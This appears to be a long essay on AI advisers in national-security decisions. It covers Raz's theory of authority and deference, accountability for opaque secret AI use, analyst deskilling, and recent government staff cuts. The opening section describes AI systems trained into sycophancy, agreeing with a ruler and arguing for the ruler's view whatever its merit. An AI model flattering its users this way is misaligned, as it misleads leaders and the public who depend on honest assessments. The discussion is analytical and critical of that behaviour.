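Rulers could usually guess why their officials flattered them. Officials want promotion or, as at the Qin court, fear punishment. The article *Putin’s ‘yes men’* explains that most dictators value loyalty over competence and reward devoted officials. A ruler who knows this can discount a minister's praise, and take it seriously when an ambitious minister risks a career to object. An AI system has no career, so its agreement can look disinterested. The reason for its agreement is harder to see because it lies in the choices of people who rated its answers during training, whom the leader will never meet.

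AI might also spare rulers from choosing between loyal advisers and competent ones. In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, Egorov and Sonin argue that competent advisers are dangerous to a dictator because they are better at judging which plotter is likely to succeed. Weak rulers therefore hire mediocre but loyal people. Rulers have less reason to fear that a very capable AI system will defect to a rival for a share of the spoils, so they could have competent analysis without taking that risk. But training can still make an AI system agree with the ruler, and it could argue for the ruler's opinion much better than a mediocre vizier could.

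Staff can also hide the leader's opinion from an AI system, which is hard to do with a close adviser. They can start a new session, leave out who is asking, and describe the president's plan as somebody else's proposal. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), AI used well could challenge leaders' assumptions and counter groupthink, but it could also make groupthink worse. Much depends on whether staff want to hear objections and are willing to pass them on to the leader.

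### Whether an echoed leader has real authority

Suppose a president favours a blockade to make a rival withdraw, asks an AI for an assessment, and receives one that agrees. Although nobody has imposed a decision on the president, the president may still lack control, depending on how they would have responded to a good objection.

If the president would have ordered the blockade without the AI's assessment, the decision rested on the president's own judgement and the AI did not take any authority away. This is true even if the decision was foolish or the assessment helped persuade others to support it.

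The case is different for a president who wanted a check and would have called off the blockade given a good reason. The decision then depended on an assessment that would have been favourable whether or not the blockade was wise, and the president had no way to notice this. This president therefore lacked real authority over the question of whether the blockade would work. Nobody else gained that authority, because the system only returned the president's first opinion with better arguments.

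The president controlled the aim, which was to make the rival withdraw, and chose the blockade freely. But because the AI analysis repeated what the president already expected, the president could achieve that aim only by luck or by consulting another source, such as a minister who disagreed or an assessment from staff who never told the system what the president wanted.

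## When deferring to AI advice is legitimate

A president who can't check an AI assessment may still be right to follow it, as most patients are right to follow their doctors. Someone who defers accepts another's judgement because of its source, without working out the answer independently. A leader who defers gives up real authority over that question but may get a better decision. Whether this exchange is fair depends on how good the advice is and on what the leader owes the people who will live with the decision.

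### Raz's service conception of authority

Joseph Raz gave the most influential answer. He thought that an authority is legitimate when it helps the people under it act on reasons they already have. Under the dependence thesis, one of three parts of this view that date from his book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. For example, a doctor should prescribe a drug because it suits the patient's illness, not because the manufacturer pays for conferences.

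According to the normal justification thesis, A normally has authority over B if B would probably act better on the reasons that apply to B by accepting A's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, gives the example of Andy, who is ill and knows nothing about medicine. Eboo, a doctor, has authority over which drug Andy takes, because Andy is more likely to get the right one by obeying. Dave is also ill, but he is a doctor and may know slightly more about the illness than Eboo. Eboo could still have authority over Dave if Dave is too upset to judge his own case well. So one president might have good reason to follow an AI system on a question that another should decide alone. Even a president who knows a rival leader well might have reason to defer if he or she is too angry to use that knowledge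 sensibly.

Under the pre-emption thesis, a legitimate directive replaces some of the reasons for and against an action instead of being added to them, because otherwise people would count those reasons twice. If an AI assessment already accounts for the departure of a rival's fleet, a president who weighs the departure again gives it too much weight. As Hershovitz explains, people may still think about the reasons a directive replaces, as long as they don't act on them. The directive replaces only reasons that the authority could have used. On a natural reading, a president could still act on a private phone call from the rival leader that the system had no information about.

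Raz revised parts of the account in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). McBride's *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (2011) quotes that article's independence condition, which limits authority to matters on which it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself. Most people would put the dose of a heart drug in this category, but not the choice of a spouse, even if a matchmaker could choose better.

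### Authority over belief and over action

Raz's account concerns authority over action, such as a police officer's authority to direct traffic. A meteorologist has authority only over belief. A forecast of rain gives listeners reason to believe it will rain, but the meteorologist can't order anyone to carry an umbrella. Similarly, an AI system that estimates the chance of an attack could have authority over belief at most. A recommendation to strike comes closer to authority over action, though the president has no duty to obey it.

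The philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks Raz's conditions grant authority to people who don't have it. In an example that McBride quotes, Darwall would manage his retirement savings best by following a financial expert's directives. Raz's test therefore seems to give the expert authority over him, yet she has no right to his obedience and he does nothing wrong by ignoring her. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, says that Raz offers "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. In Darwall's own theory, an obligation involves someone's standing to demand that a person meet it. In an example from Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Second-Person Standpoint*, if I promise you ten pounds of butter in exchange for ten guns, you may demand the butter.

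Raz replied that the expert has authority only over belief. She knows which pension fund Darwall should choose if he is going to invest in one. Once he believes her, he knows this as well as she does and gains nothing more by treating her words as orders. Star and Delmas (2011) side with Raz on what they consider Darwall's strongest criticism, but they prefer a third account of authority to Raz's or Darwall's.

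The word "if" in Raz's reply helps separate conditional AI advice from unconditional advice. A system might know that if the president is going to impose a blockade, a certain group of ships could enforce it. To advise the president to impose one, it would also have to know whether the aim was worth the danger. McBride points out that the financial expert would likewise need much broader knowledge to tell Darwall simply to invest.

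Raz's reply fits a crisis less well in one respect. A president who believes an AI assessment that a blockade will work knows the conclusion but not what it depends on. If the rival moves two submarines an hour later, the president has to ask the system again. A leader can therefore depend on a system throughout a crisis even though nobody gives it authority over action.

### The case for following the AI every time

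Suppose an AI system is right in 90% of cases and the leader, working alone, is right in 70%. If the leader replaces the system's answer with personal judgement in some share *s* of cases, the share of correct decisions is

90% + *s*(*l* − *a*),

where *l* and *a* are the leader's and the system's accuracy in the cases the leader takes over. Overriding the system helps only if *l* is greater than *a* in those cases.

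| What the leader does | Share of decisions that are right |
|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 90% |
| Uses personal judgement in a random fifth of cases | 86% |
| Uses personal judgement in a fifth of cases where the leader is right 80% of the time and the AI 60% | 94% |
| Always uses personal judgement | 70% |

The third policy is the best, but the leader has to recognise the right fifth of cases. Disagreement with the system is a poor guide. If the questions have yes-or-no answers and the leader's errors are unrelated to the system's, the two will disagree in 34% of cases, and the leader will be right in only about one in five of those. The leader needs some further reason to think the system handles a case badly, such as a rival behaving unlike any government in the historical record.

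Raz took no position on whether clearly wrong directives are binding. He argued only that an authority could still do its job if they weren't, because people can spot a clear mistake without redoing the reasoning behind it. In *The Morality of Freedom* he imagines a long sum in which only one number has a decimal fraction. Anyone can see that a whole-number answer is wrong, even if the error is tiny, but an answer that is off by thousands may look normal until someone redoes the sum. A president could likewise reject a report that a missile will cross an ocean in four minutes, but might not notice a disastrous misjudgement of a rival's intentions. Letting leaders disregard clearly wrong advice therefore might not protect them from the most dangerous errors.

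### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Linda Zagzebski, a philosopher of knowledge, applies pre-emption to belief. On her view, an authority's belief replaces a person's own reasons on the question rather than adding to them. The authorities she describes are people, trusted because they formed their beliefs conscientiously. An AI system may have no beliefs, but that need not prevent people from relying on it, since they rely on thermometers without thinking that thermometers believe anything. It is harder to judge how the system reached its conclusion, because if the system is opaque, a leader can judge little except its record of results.

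Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, objects that people who set aside all their own reasons have no way to notice when an expert says something outrageous. She thinks people should treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence to weigh, often very strong evidence. Some critics of Raz make a similar point about action. According to *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, Noam Gur accepts that there can be reasons not to act on other reasons, but denies that it is reasonable to exclude valid reasons completely.

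The two approaches can lead to different decisions. Imagine that an attack initially seems as likely as not. The AI, which is right 90% of the time, reports that one is coming, while the leader, who is right 70% of the time, has independently concluded that it isn't. A leader who lets the AI's answer replace that conclusion will think an attack is 90% likely. One who weighs both will put it at

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 79%.

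Both leaders think an attack is more likely than not, so they would give the same answer in a yes-or-no forecast. The difference of 11 percentage points matters if they will order an irreversible action only above a certain level of confidence.

Weighing the two conclusions gives the better estimate here because the leader's is independent of the AI's. If the leader's doubts came from the same reports the system had already used, weighing them could count the same evidence twice, as Raz warned. Petrov's doubt that a real first strike would involve only five missiles did not come from the satellite system. If he had let the computer's output replace that reason, he would have lost one of his best grounds for reporting a false alarm.

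### Whether the premises hold in a crisis

The argument for following the AI assumes that it is right 90% of the time and the leader 70%. McBride reads Raz's reply to Darwall as requiring that an authority know better than the person who follows it, and that this person be able to know that it does. Excellent judgement is therefore not enough if it can't be proven. There have been too few strategic crises to show that a system is right about them 90% of the time.

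This uncertainty doesn't automatically favour the leader, because nobody has measured the leader's 70% either, and most heads of government have handled few crises in which another country might attack. Raz's test depends only on which of the two would do better. If a leader thinks the system's accuracy in crises is equally likely to match its 90% record or fall to 50%, its expected accuracy is 70%, the same as the leader's. Deferring would then bring no gain in accuracy, so even a small reason to decide personally would be enough.

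To satisfy the dependence thesis, the system's advice must rest on the right aims. It could fail if the system followed a vendor's hidden priorities, but also if it shared all the president's own aims, because some of them are bad reasons for a president to act on. Hershovitz gives the example of a baseball commissioner who supports the Milwaukee Brewers and must not let this affect official decisions. A president who hopes a short war will help win an election is in a similar position. The advice should be based on the reasons that go with the office, even if that disappoints the president.

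Even perfect factual advice doesn't settle how much risk a country should take. Let *S* be the harm of striking when no attack was coming, and *W* the harm that a strike would prevent if one was. Striking first does less expected harm than waiting only if the chance of attack is above

*S* / (*S* + *W*).

If *S* is four times *W*, the threshold is 80%. If *S* is nineteen times *W*, it is 95%. Given the same estimate of 90%, a leader with the first threshold would strike and a leader with the second would wait, without either making a factual mistake. The first leader would also wait if weighing an independent doubt lowered the estimate to 79%. A system that recommends a strike has used some such threshold, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately.

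Hershovitz argues that experts on moral and political questions are harder to identify than experts on medicine or music, if moral experts exist at all. An AI system could help a president see what each threshold implies, or find inconsistencies in the president's answers. But a good record of predicting attacks is no evidence that the system would be right about how many foreign lives a country may risk to protect its own.

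The remaining condition is independence. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, contrasts Raz with Robert Wolff, who held that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. A president has a weak claim to this kind of autonomy in a crisis, because insisting on a less accurate personal judgement, such as whether missiles have been launched, puts other people's lives at risk.

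The public has the better claim. People might reasonably want to decide, through someone they elected, whether their country will fight for an ally, even if a machine would choose slightly better. It is hard to say how much accuracy they should give up for this, but it probably depends on how many people would die from the worse choice. The claim is much weaker in a dictatorship, where the public has no such say.

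### What leaders owe the people they act for

Raz's test compares how well people act with and without an authority, and Hershovitz thinks this is the wrong test for democratic government. We often object when a government makes an important decision behind closed doors, even a good one, because secrecy disrespects citizens who are supposed to govern themselves. By contrast, we don't mind whether a doctor reads the medical literature or asks a colleague, provided the treatment is right. In a later paper, *The Authority of Law* (2011), Hershovitz suggests that the point of authority may be to create relationships of accountability. Rondel (2012) also argues, in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, that Raz's account can't convincingly explain democratic authority.

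These critics are discussing a government's authority over citizens, whereas an AI adviser would at most have authority over the government. The two are connected because a president could pass Raz's test by following an AI system and still leave citizens with nobody who can explain why they are at war. Hershovitz (2010), in *The Role of Authority*, argues that being able to perform a role gives someone authority only if the practice the role belongs to is also justified. So it would not be enough to show that an AI system gives better advice than the president's staff. Someone would also have to justify an arrangement in which its advice decides whether a country fights.

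A fair defence of relying on AI in general is that voters choose leaders partly for how they choose and use advisers, and have always tolerated secret intelligence. This defence works only if voters can eventually find out how a leader used AI and judge the result.

In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter describes public reason theories, which hold that political decisions need reasons everyone could in principle accept, so it is not enough for an expert's claim to be accurate. Erskine and Miller similarly point out that other countries expect a state to justify going to war. A leader who said only that "the software put the chance of attack at 92%" would give neither citizens nor foreign governments anything to assess.

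AI can still help a leader meet this demand. In October 1962 the American ambassador showed the UN Security Council photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. If an AI system had picked those photographs out of a million others, they would have been just as good a reason, because other people could look at them. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the Council that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories. The claim was false, but he had made it publicly, so others could test it and later disprove it.

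A leader can defer to AI about where to look for evidence and still give public reasons for a decision. Giving reasons is much harder when the evidence for war is an AI's judgement about a rival's intentions and no one can trace how it was reached. In a missile warning, the leader could explain the decision only afterwards, if at all.

The duty to explain also applies to inaction. A president who ignored an accurate warning because its basis was opaque would owe the survivors an explanation. "I couldn't have justified acting on it" might be a poor explanation if the system had an excellent record and the president could have moved people to safety.

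### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, uses the term "double black box" for opaque AI used in secret national security decisions. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she argues that AI will make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a government has acted lawfully and chosen well, and who is responsible if it has not. Even the people making the decisions may not fully understand them. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports Deeks's warning that the executive may be able to avoid justifying its decisions by citing both classification and software that can't be explained.

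Secrecy and the difficulty of explaining a model's answers need different remedies. A government can show a secret document to a committee with the right clearance, or release it after 30 years, but neither step would explain why a model gave a particular answer.

Secrecy can also hide the use of AI in a decision. Reviewing Deeks's book in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) notes that legislators may not know whether officials used AI to produce a key intelligence report. If they don't, they can't tell which incidents to investigate. They may not be eager to investigate either, because both parties agree that the United States needs AI to compete with China.

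Deeks proposes that Congress regulate high-risk uses of AI with a statute modelled on the one for covert action, and Handrinos reports that the statute could require the president to sign off on them. A signature would make it hard for a president to deny having chosen to rely on a system, but it would not show that the president had reason to believe any particular warning. Patel doubts that the covert action model transfers easily, because a covert operation is a distinct event, whereas an AI system may run all day. Congress would have to specify which AI-assisted decisions it wanted to hear about, and might lack the expertise to judge them. Patel also wants the government to review more material for release, as it has done with some opinions of its secret surveillance court.

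### Accountability without a full record

Later inquiries depend on records of how leaders reached their decisions. The Australian National University's *Discussing AI, Automated Systems, and the Future of War Seminar Series* summarises work by Sarah Logan, a scholar of international relations, who argues that AI does not produce the documents that bureaucracies rely on for accountability. But Logan thinks people can still assign responsibility without a complete account of what happened, as judges did at the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

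Those judges were not scientists, but they had to assess new kinds of forensic evidence. In the trial of the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić, evidence from mass graves corroborated survivors' accounts of executions. In the trial of Vujadin Popović, the defence called its own experts to attack the DNA identification of victims, but the judges concluded that this testimony strengthened the case that the DNA analysis was reliable. The tribunal scrutinised satellite photographs less closely. The United States supplied them on condition that nobody discuss in court how it had obtained them, and the tribunal accepted them as authentic largely because they came from the United States.

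Logan draws three lessons for AI: corroborate its output with other sources, let people contest it, and establish where the material came from. The first two are persuasive, and a government could follow them in a slow crisis by giving the evidence to another team and asking it to challenge the assessment. The satellite case is a less reassuring precedent, because an AI vendor could cite trade secrets, much as the United States cited national security, and ask everyone to trust its reputation.

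The gap in the record may also be smaller than Logan suggests. If officials saved their questions and the system's answers along with the records that Niu proposes, an inquiry would have a fuller account than most meeting minutes provide, although the system's stated reasons might not be its real ones. In any case, a tribunal has years to weigh the evidence. It can show afterwards whether a leader had good grounds for trusting a warning, but by then a mistaken war may already have killed people.

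### What each view permits

An AI system might tell a president that there is a 90% chance a rival will launch missiles within the hour, and recommend striking the launchers first. The views above differ on how far the president could legitimately defer to this advice.

| View | What the president may do | What deference cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Raz | Adopt the estimate, if there is good reason to think the system judges such questions better than the president | Matters that people should decide for themselves |
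| Lackey | Treat the estimate as strong evidence | How much weight to give independent reasons for doubt |
| Darwall | Believe the estimate and act on it | Whether the president has any duty to do as the system recommends |
| Hershovitz | Use the system as part of a process that citizens can hold to account | Whether the country should go to war |
| Deeks and Logan | Rely on the system if others can later examine and contest its use | Who answers for the decision |

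None of these views makes a strike legitimate just because the system recommended it. They differ more over whether a president may rely on an accurate estimate that nobody can explain. Raz's conditions would allow this if the system had proved reliable on similar questions, while Hershovitz's objections suggest that citizens would still be entitled to an account of the evidence.

The choice between these answers should depend on what the president plans to do with the estimate. An unexplained warning from a system with a good record is reason enough to move to a shelter, put bomber crews on alert and telephone the rival. Before starting a war, the president should also have evidence that other people can examine, and should personally decide how much risk of a mistaken attack the country ought to accept.

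## Loss of expertise in foreign ministries and intelligence agencies

Evidence that others can examine helps a president only if some of them know enough to evaluate it. A leader who can't judge an AI assessment may still keep real authority if someone on the staff could have done the analysis without AI. That person can spot a bad assessment, explain what a good one depends on, and write a replacement if the system fails. Michael Morell could tell Obama why the estimates about bin Laden differed because he had weighed the evidence himself.

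Expert staff also make it easier for a leader to investigate. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a leader with the stronger adviser settles 14.5% of decisions personally. If losing staff made investigating twice as burdensome, the leader's best level of effort would halve, from 1 − *ea* to (1 − *ea*)/2, and the share of decisions settled personally would fall to about 7%.

### How automation removes practice

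The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they think a machine will do it better than a person. They then ask the person to watch the machine and take over when it fails, which takes more skill than the original job. But people lose skills they don't use, so someone who has watched a machine for years may be a beginner when it fails. Bainbridge also noticed that the automated plants of the time depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, experience the next generation would not have.

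In an intelligence agency or foreign ministry, the process might go like this:

1. AI takes over routine work such as translating, summarising cables and writing first drafts.
2. The agency hires fewer junior staff, and those it does hire get less practice with raw material.
3. Experienced analysts retire, and fewer of their successors can tell when an assessment is wrong.
4. Managers rely more on AI because fewer people can work without it, and so hand over more of the work.

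An agency may not notice its loss of expertise for years. Suppose it hires 10 analysts a year, and each needs five years of routine work to become an expert, then stays for another fifteen. It has 200 analysts, 150 of them experts. Then it gives the routine work to AI and stops hiring.

| Years after hiring stops | Experts, if hiring never resumes | Experts, if hiring resumes after ten years |
|---|---|---|
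| 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 5 | 150 | 150 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 0 | 50 |
| 30 | 0 | 150 |

Over five years the agency cuts its staff by a quarter without losing any experts, which looks like a success. If it reverses the policy in year ten, the number of experts still falls by half before recovering. The example also assumes that the remaining experts stay as skilled as they were, which Bainbridge would have doubted.

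### Measured deskilling in other fields

The most widely discussed evidence of deskilling from AI comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI to find growths in the bowel in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

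Lost skill may not explain the whole drop in detection. The study had no comparison clinics without AI, and the clinics performed many more colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been busier or the patients different. Even with AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found on their own before AI was introduced. Since AI should have improved detection, something besides skill had probably changed.

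A study of pilots suggests that automation puts mental skills at more risk than manual ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they seldom practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. An analyst's work is more like these mental tasks than like flying by hand.

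Beginners who rely on AI may never acquire a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and didn't finish the work significantly faster. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score higher than those who just had it write the code. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues found a similar effect among nearly a thousand Turkish school students. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in maths practice than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints rather than answers largely avoided the harm.

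It is unclear how far these results apply to political analysis. A laboratory can tell a doctor within days whether a growth was an adenoma, but an analyst who reports that a rival is bluffing may never learn whether the report was right. The Polish decline came to light because clinics record how many adenomas they find. Analysts get so little feedback that their skills could decline without anyone noticing.

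Analysts may also have less forecasting skill to lose. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) found that the predictions of 284 experts were, on average, worse than those of simple rules that extrapolated from the past. But analysts do more than forecast. Someone who has read a country's newspapers for fifteen years may know that an alarming phrase appears in every anniversary speech, or that two generals who supposedly met haven't spoken since 2019. This knowledge, which none of these experiments measured, is probably what would let an analyst catch a bad AI assessment, and it comes from the routine reading that AI is most likely to take over.

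### Staff losses since 2025

The American government has lost experts much faster than the gradual process above would predict. The State Department began laying off 1,107 civil servants and 246 diplomats in July 2025, and expected nearly 3,000 departures in all, according to Bloomberg's *State Department Starts Laying Off 1,300 Staff in Major Purge* (2025). That December the American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, estimated that the Foreign Service had lost up to one in four members since January. That estimate includes people whose agencies closed. Thousands of diplomats and civil servants lost their jobs when Secretary of State Marco Rubio dismantled the US Agency for International Development, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reports. The union estimates that the State Department alone lost roughly 2,000 foreign service officers in 2025, according to a CNN story on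 KEYT's website, which adds that the department has started hiring new diplomats.

Some of the lost expertise was on countries where it was soon urgently needed. The department merged its Iran office with its Iraq office before the war with Iran. A report carried by PBS, based on interviews with more than a dozen current and former officials, found that such choices were limiting the country's ability to handle a global emergency. Many of those interviewed had recently left the government and may have had grievances, but they also knew what the missing staff used to do.

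The department's small intelligence bureau, which dissented from the claims about Iraq's nuclear programme in 2002, also lost several senior analysts of Russia and Ukraine in the layoffs, though it kept others who cover those countries, according to The Kyiv Independent. According to *How the Secretary of State Degraded his Own Intelligence Agency*, published by The Steady State, an advocacy group of former officials, the bureau's analysts have no overlapping subjects, unlike those at the CIA, and it can't bring in colleagues from elsewhere in a crisis. One of the analysts it lost had spent nearly 20 years on Russia's relations with the Middle East, including Iran. Dismissing one analyst from an office like this could remove the only person able to see that an AI assessment was wrong.

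The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, had about 2,000 staff in January 2025 and about 1,300 by mid-June 2026. By July it had little more than half its original number, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). Its National Intelligence Council, which presents the agencies' joint judgement to policymakers, had lost about 20 people, including senior officers responsible for analysis on Russia, China and Europe. An American official told Lillis, Holmes and colleagues that the council was "severely understaffed" (*Trump’s new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil*).

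These numbers overstate how much expertise left the government. The office borrows much of its staff from other agencies, and many of the people counted as fired went back to their old jobs. In November its new director, Jay Clayton, was asking some of them to return, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). Still, an analyst who goes back to the CIA may no longer be able to compare its assessments with those of other agencies.

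Less is public about the CIA. In May 2025 The Washington Post reported plans to cut about 1,200 jobs there over several years, partly by hiring fewer people. *La CIA en crisis, los riesgos del éxodo masivo de agentes* (2026), in the Argentine defence magazine DefOnline, describes an exodus of the people who built the agency's human networks. That is weak evidence about the CIA's analysts, who do a different job.

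Other governments also plan to cut staff. The British Foreign Office said in 2025 that it expected to reduce its workforce by 15% to 25%, and Germany's coalition agreed that year to reduce federal administrative staff by 8% by 2029. These plans are meant to save money across whole organisations, and don't show how many political analysts' jobs will be cut.

### Political cuts and replacement by AI

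Governments made these cuts while promoting AI, but that timing does not by itself show that AI replaced the staff. The State Department has its own chatbot, StateChat, for tasks such as drafting and translation. The CIA has turned its digital innovation office into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which SC Media describes as focusing on cybersecurity and data infrastructure. Britain has given civil servants a set of AI tools called Humphrey.

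In the United States, the evidence points mostly to politics and budgets rather than AI. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report by Congress's spending watchdog, GAO, found that staff numbers fell at every major agency in 2025. Nearly 378,000 people left the federal government and about 127,000 joined, a net loss of about 251,000. Cuts on that scale didn't single out work that AI could do.

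The officials responsible also gave other reasons for the layoffs. The State Department's notices to staff mentioned aligning the foreign service with the secretary's priorities (Defense One, 2025). Rubio told reporters that "if you close the bureau, you don't need those positions" (Fortune, 2025). The department also laid off some of its AI teams, FedScoop reports, which makes it less likely that the cuts were meant to prepare for replacing diplomats with software.

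President Trump said of the intelligence director's office that there were "a lot of people in there that shouldn't be there", according to the Miami Herald. Tulsi Gabbard, the director until June 2026, justified an earlier round of cuts by citing duplication and projected savings of nearly $1 billion a year. 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%* reports that those cuts also covered technology systems and duplicate analytic tools. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed limiting the office to 650 full-time staff, according to MeriTalk.

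People disagree about whether these reasons were sincere. Julia Curlee, who left the CIA after 20 years as an analyst, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the office seemed to be "a fat target to punish the ‘deep state’". Curlee and Feinberg (2026) complain in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* that the office has become less rigorous and less neutral. However, Lillis and colleagues report broad agreement in both parties that the office had grown too large. None of these accounts attributes the cuts to AI.

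How easily a government can recover lost expertise depends on why it was lost. Clayton can ask former staff to come back because they already know the work. If AI had removed the junior posts in which people learn the work, there would eventually be no trained former staff to ask.

A president in a crisis next month would lack these experts whatever the cause of their departure. Political cuts can also lead to reliance on AI later, because a desk officer who takes over two more countries has a strong reason to let a model summarise their cables. Agencies could show whether this is happening by publishing which tasks departed staff did and who or what does them now.

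### Whether AI frees analysts for harder questions

AI could also make the remaining experts more useful. Kahn compares AI with hydraulics and autopilot, which freed pilots from the constant physical effort of keeping early aircraft stable and let them supervise the flight. She expects AI to give officials more time for strategic choices in the same way, but warns that they may rely on it too much. Pilots in the simulator study kept their manual skills, which partly supports the comparison, but they showed weaknesses in the thinking that supervision requires.

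Wider coverage is probably the better argument for AI analysis. No small bureau can read every newspaper, broadcast and speech from a region, and a model can search material in languages that nobody on the desk speaks. It could also help a new analyst when the only expert on a country is on leave. Without AI, many lesser crises may not be analyzed at all.

Whether AI gives analysts more time to think depends on how managers use the hours it saves. Suppose an analyst who covers one country spends six hours of an eight-hour day reading and summarising, which leaves two for judgement. If AI cuts the reading and summarising to two hours, the analyst has six for judgement. But if managers then assign the analyst two more countries that need as much reading, only two hours remain for judgement on all three, or 40 minutes each, a third of the time the first country got before.

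REASON, an American intelligence research programme, is developing AI that comments on analysts' written reports, suggests evidence they overlooked and points out weak reasoning. Because analysts still have to write the report first, this should preserve more skill than asking them to edit a machine's draft, much as hints did less harm to the Turkish students than answers did.

### Training people to work without the machine

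Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo proposes that governments protect human skill through education, routine challenges to AI recommendations, and institutions that reward people who raise such challenges. Officials would learn how training data can skew a model's output, then practise in role-playing games about decisions to go to war. Separate teams would attack the assumptions behind an assessment, and senior leaders would have to show that they want to hear bad news. Heng accepts that trained analysts may become overconfident or complacent, and that busy agencies may be unwilling to release people for regular courses.

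Much of this training is about AI, which solves only part of the problem. An analyst can know that models can miss unusual cases without knowing whether a particular claim about Iran's leadership is wrong. The sociologist Jenny Davis addresses this more directly with a proposal that Erskine, in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, summarises as putting "experts-in-the-loop". People who know the subject, such as intelligence specialists, would take part in the decision. They would receive basic technical training, but governments would also keep training and assessing them in their own field. Davis considers people with mainly technical skills inadequate for this role.

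Analysts would also need regular practice at producing assessments without AI. Bainbridge recommended that operators sometimes run the process by hand, or use a simulator if they couldn't. An agency could have each team write one assessment a month from raw reports, and hold an occasional crisis exercise with the AI switched off. Bainbridge also observed that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because people rarely have to step in. An agency that adopted AI to save money would have to spend some of the savings on having analysts do work that the AI could do faster.

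### Moral skill

Leaders and their advisers might lose moral skill as well as analytical skill. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that people learn moral judgement through repeated practice, like other skills. If machines handle the situations that require moral judgement, people may never learn to judge well. One of her examples is military automation. She also thinks technology could improve moral skill if people designed it to.

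Neil Renic applies a similar argument to decisions to go to war. According to Erskine, Renic thinks the speed and false confidence of AI-assisted decisions make people less sensitive to the tragic side of violence, and so more likely to use force unwisely. He proposes leaving some slack in the process, even if that makes it less efficient, so that people can respond when conditions change in ways the software can't handle. He would also use virtual reality exercises to find the speed at which people stop reasoning about ethics or can no longer intervene. Karina Vold, who is more hopeful about decision support, also warns of "moral and cognitive atrophy" in its users.

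The evidence on other skills makes this plausible, but nobody has measured it in leaders. Presidents seldom decide whether to start a war, so few get much practice at that decision with or without AI. They get more practice at smaller decisions, such as whether to bargain for a hostage or impose sanctions that will hurt civilians. Renic's worry is more convincing if leaders get used to receiving those choices as ranked lists, with the harm to people already converted into scores. But an AI system could also describe that harm in more detail than a hurried aide would, which might improve a leader's judgement.

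### Measuring analysts' unaided performance

Agencies could find out whether analysts are losing skill by testing them without AI before they start using it and at intervals afterwards. In the tests, analysts could forecast events whose outcomes will be known within months, and assess raw reports from old cases in which the truth later emerged. Introducing AI in some offices a year before others would provide the comparison group that the Polish study lacked. Agencies would need separate results for new analysts, since experienced analysts' high scores could hide beginners' low scores in an overall average.

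An agency would need about 350 answers before and 350 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct answers from 70% to 60%. It would need more if answers from the same analyst tend to be right or wrong together. A hundred analysts could provide roughly enough by answering four questions in each round. Britain has already run a larger exercise, a forecasting tournament called Cosmic Bazaar, in which 1,300 civil servants answered questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan.

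If unaided scores held steady while analysts with AI did better, Kahn's optimism would look justified. If unaided scores fell, the agency might still produce better assessments overall, but fewer of its people could correct them or replace the system. To tell which has happened, an agency needs scores from before its analysts depended on AI, and agencies now adopting it have little time left to collect them.

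## Political reasons to follow or reject AI analysis

A leader may approve an AI assessment even after staff have found a flaw in it, because a leader's willingness to reject bad advice depends partly on politics. Leaders have to consider what voters, legislators, generals and party colleagues will think if a decision goes badly, and whether those people will find out that AI was involved.

### Credit and blame

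The political consequences of an AI warning depend on whether the leader followed it and whether it was right.

| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leader followed it | Credit, some of which may go to the software | Blame, which the leader may try to share with the software or its supplier |
| Leader rejected it | Blame for ignoring a recorded warning | Credit for good judgement, if anyone finds out |

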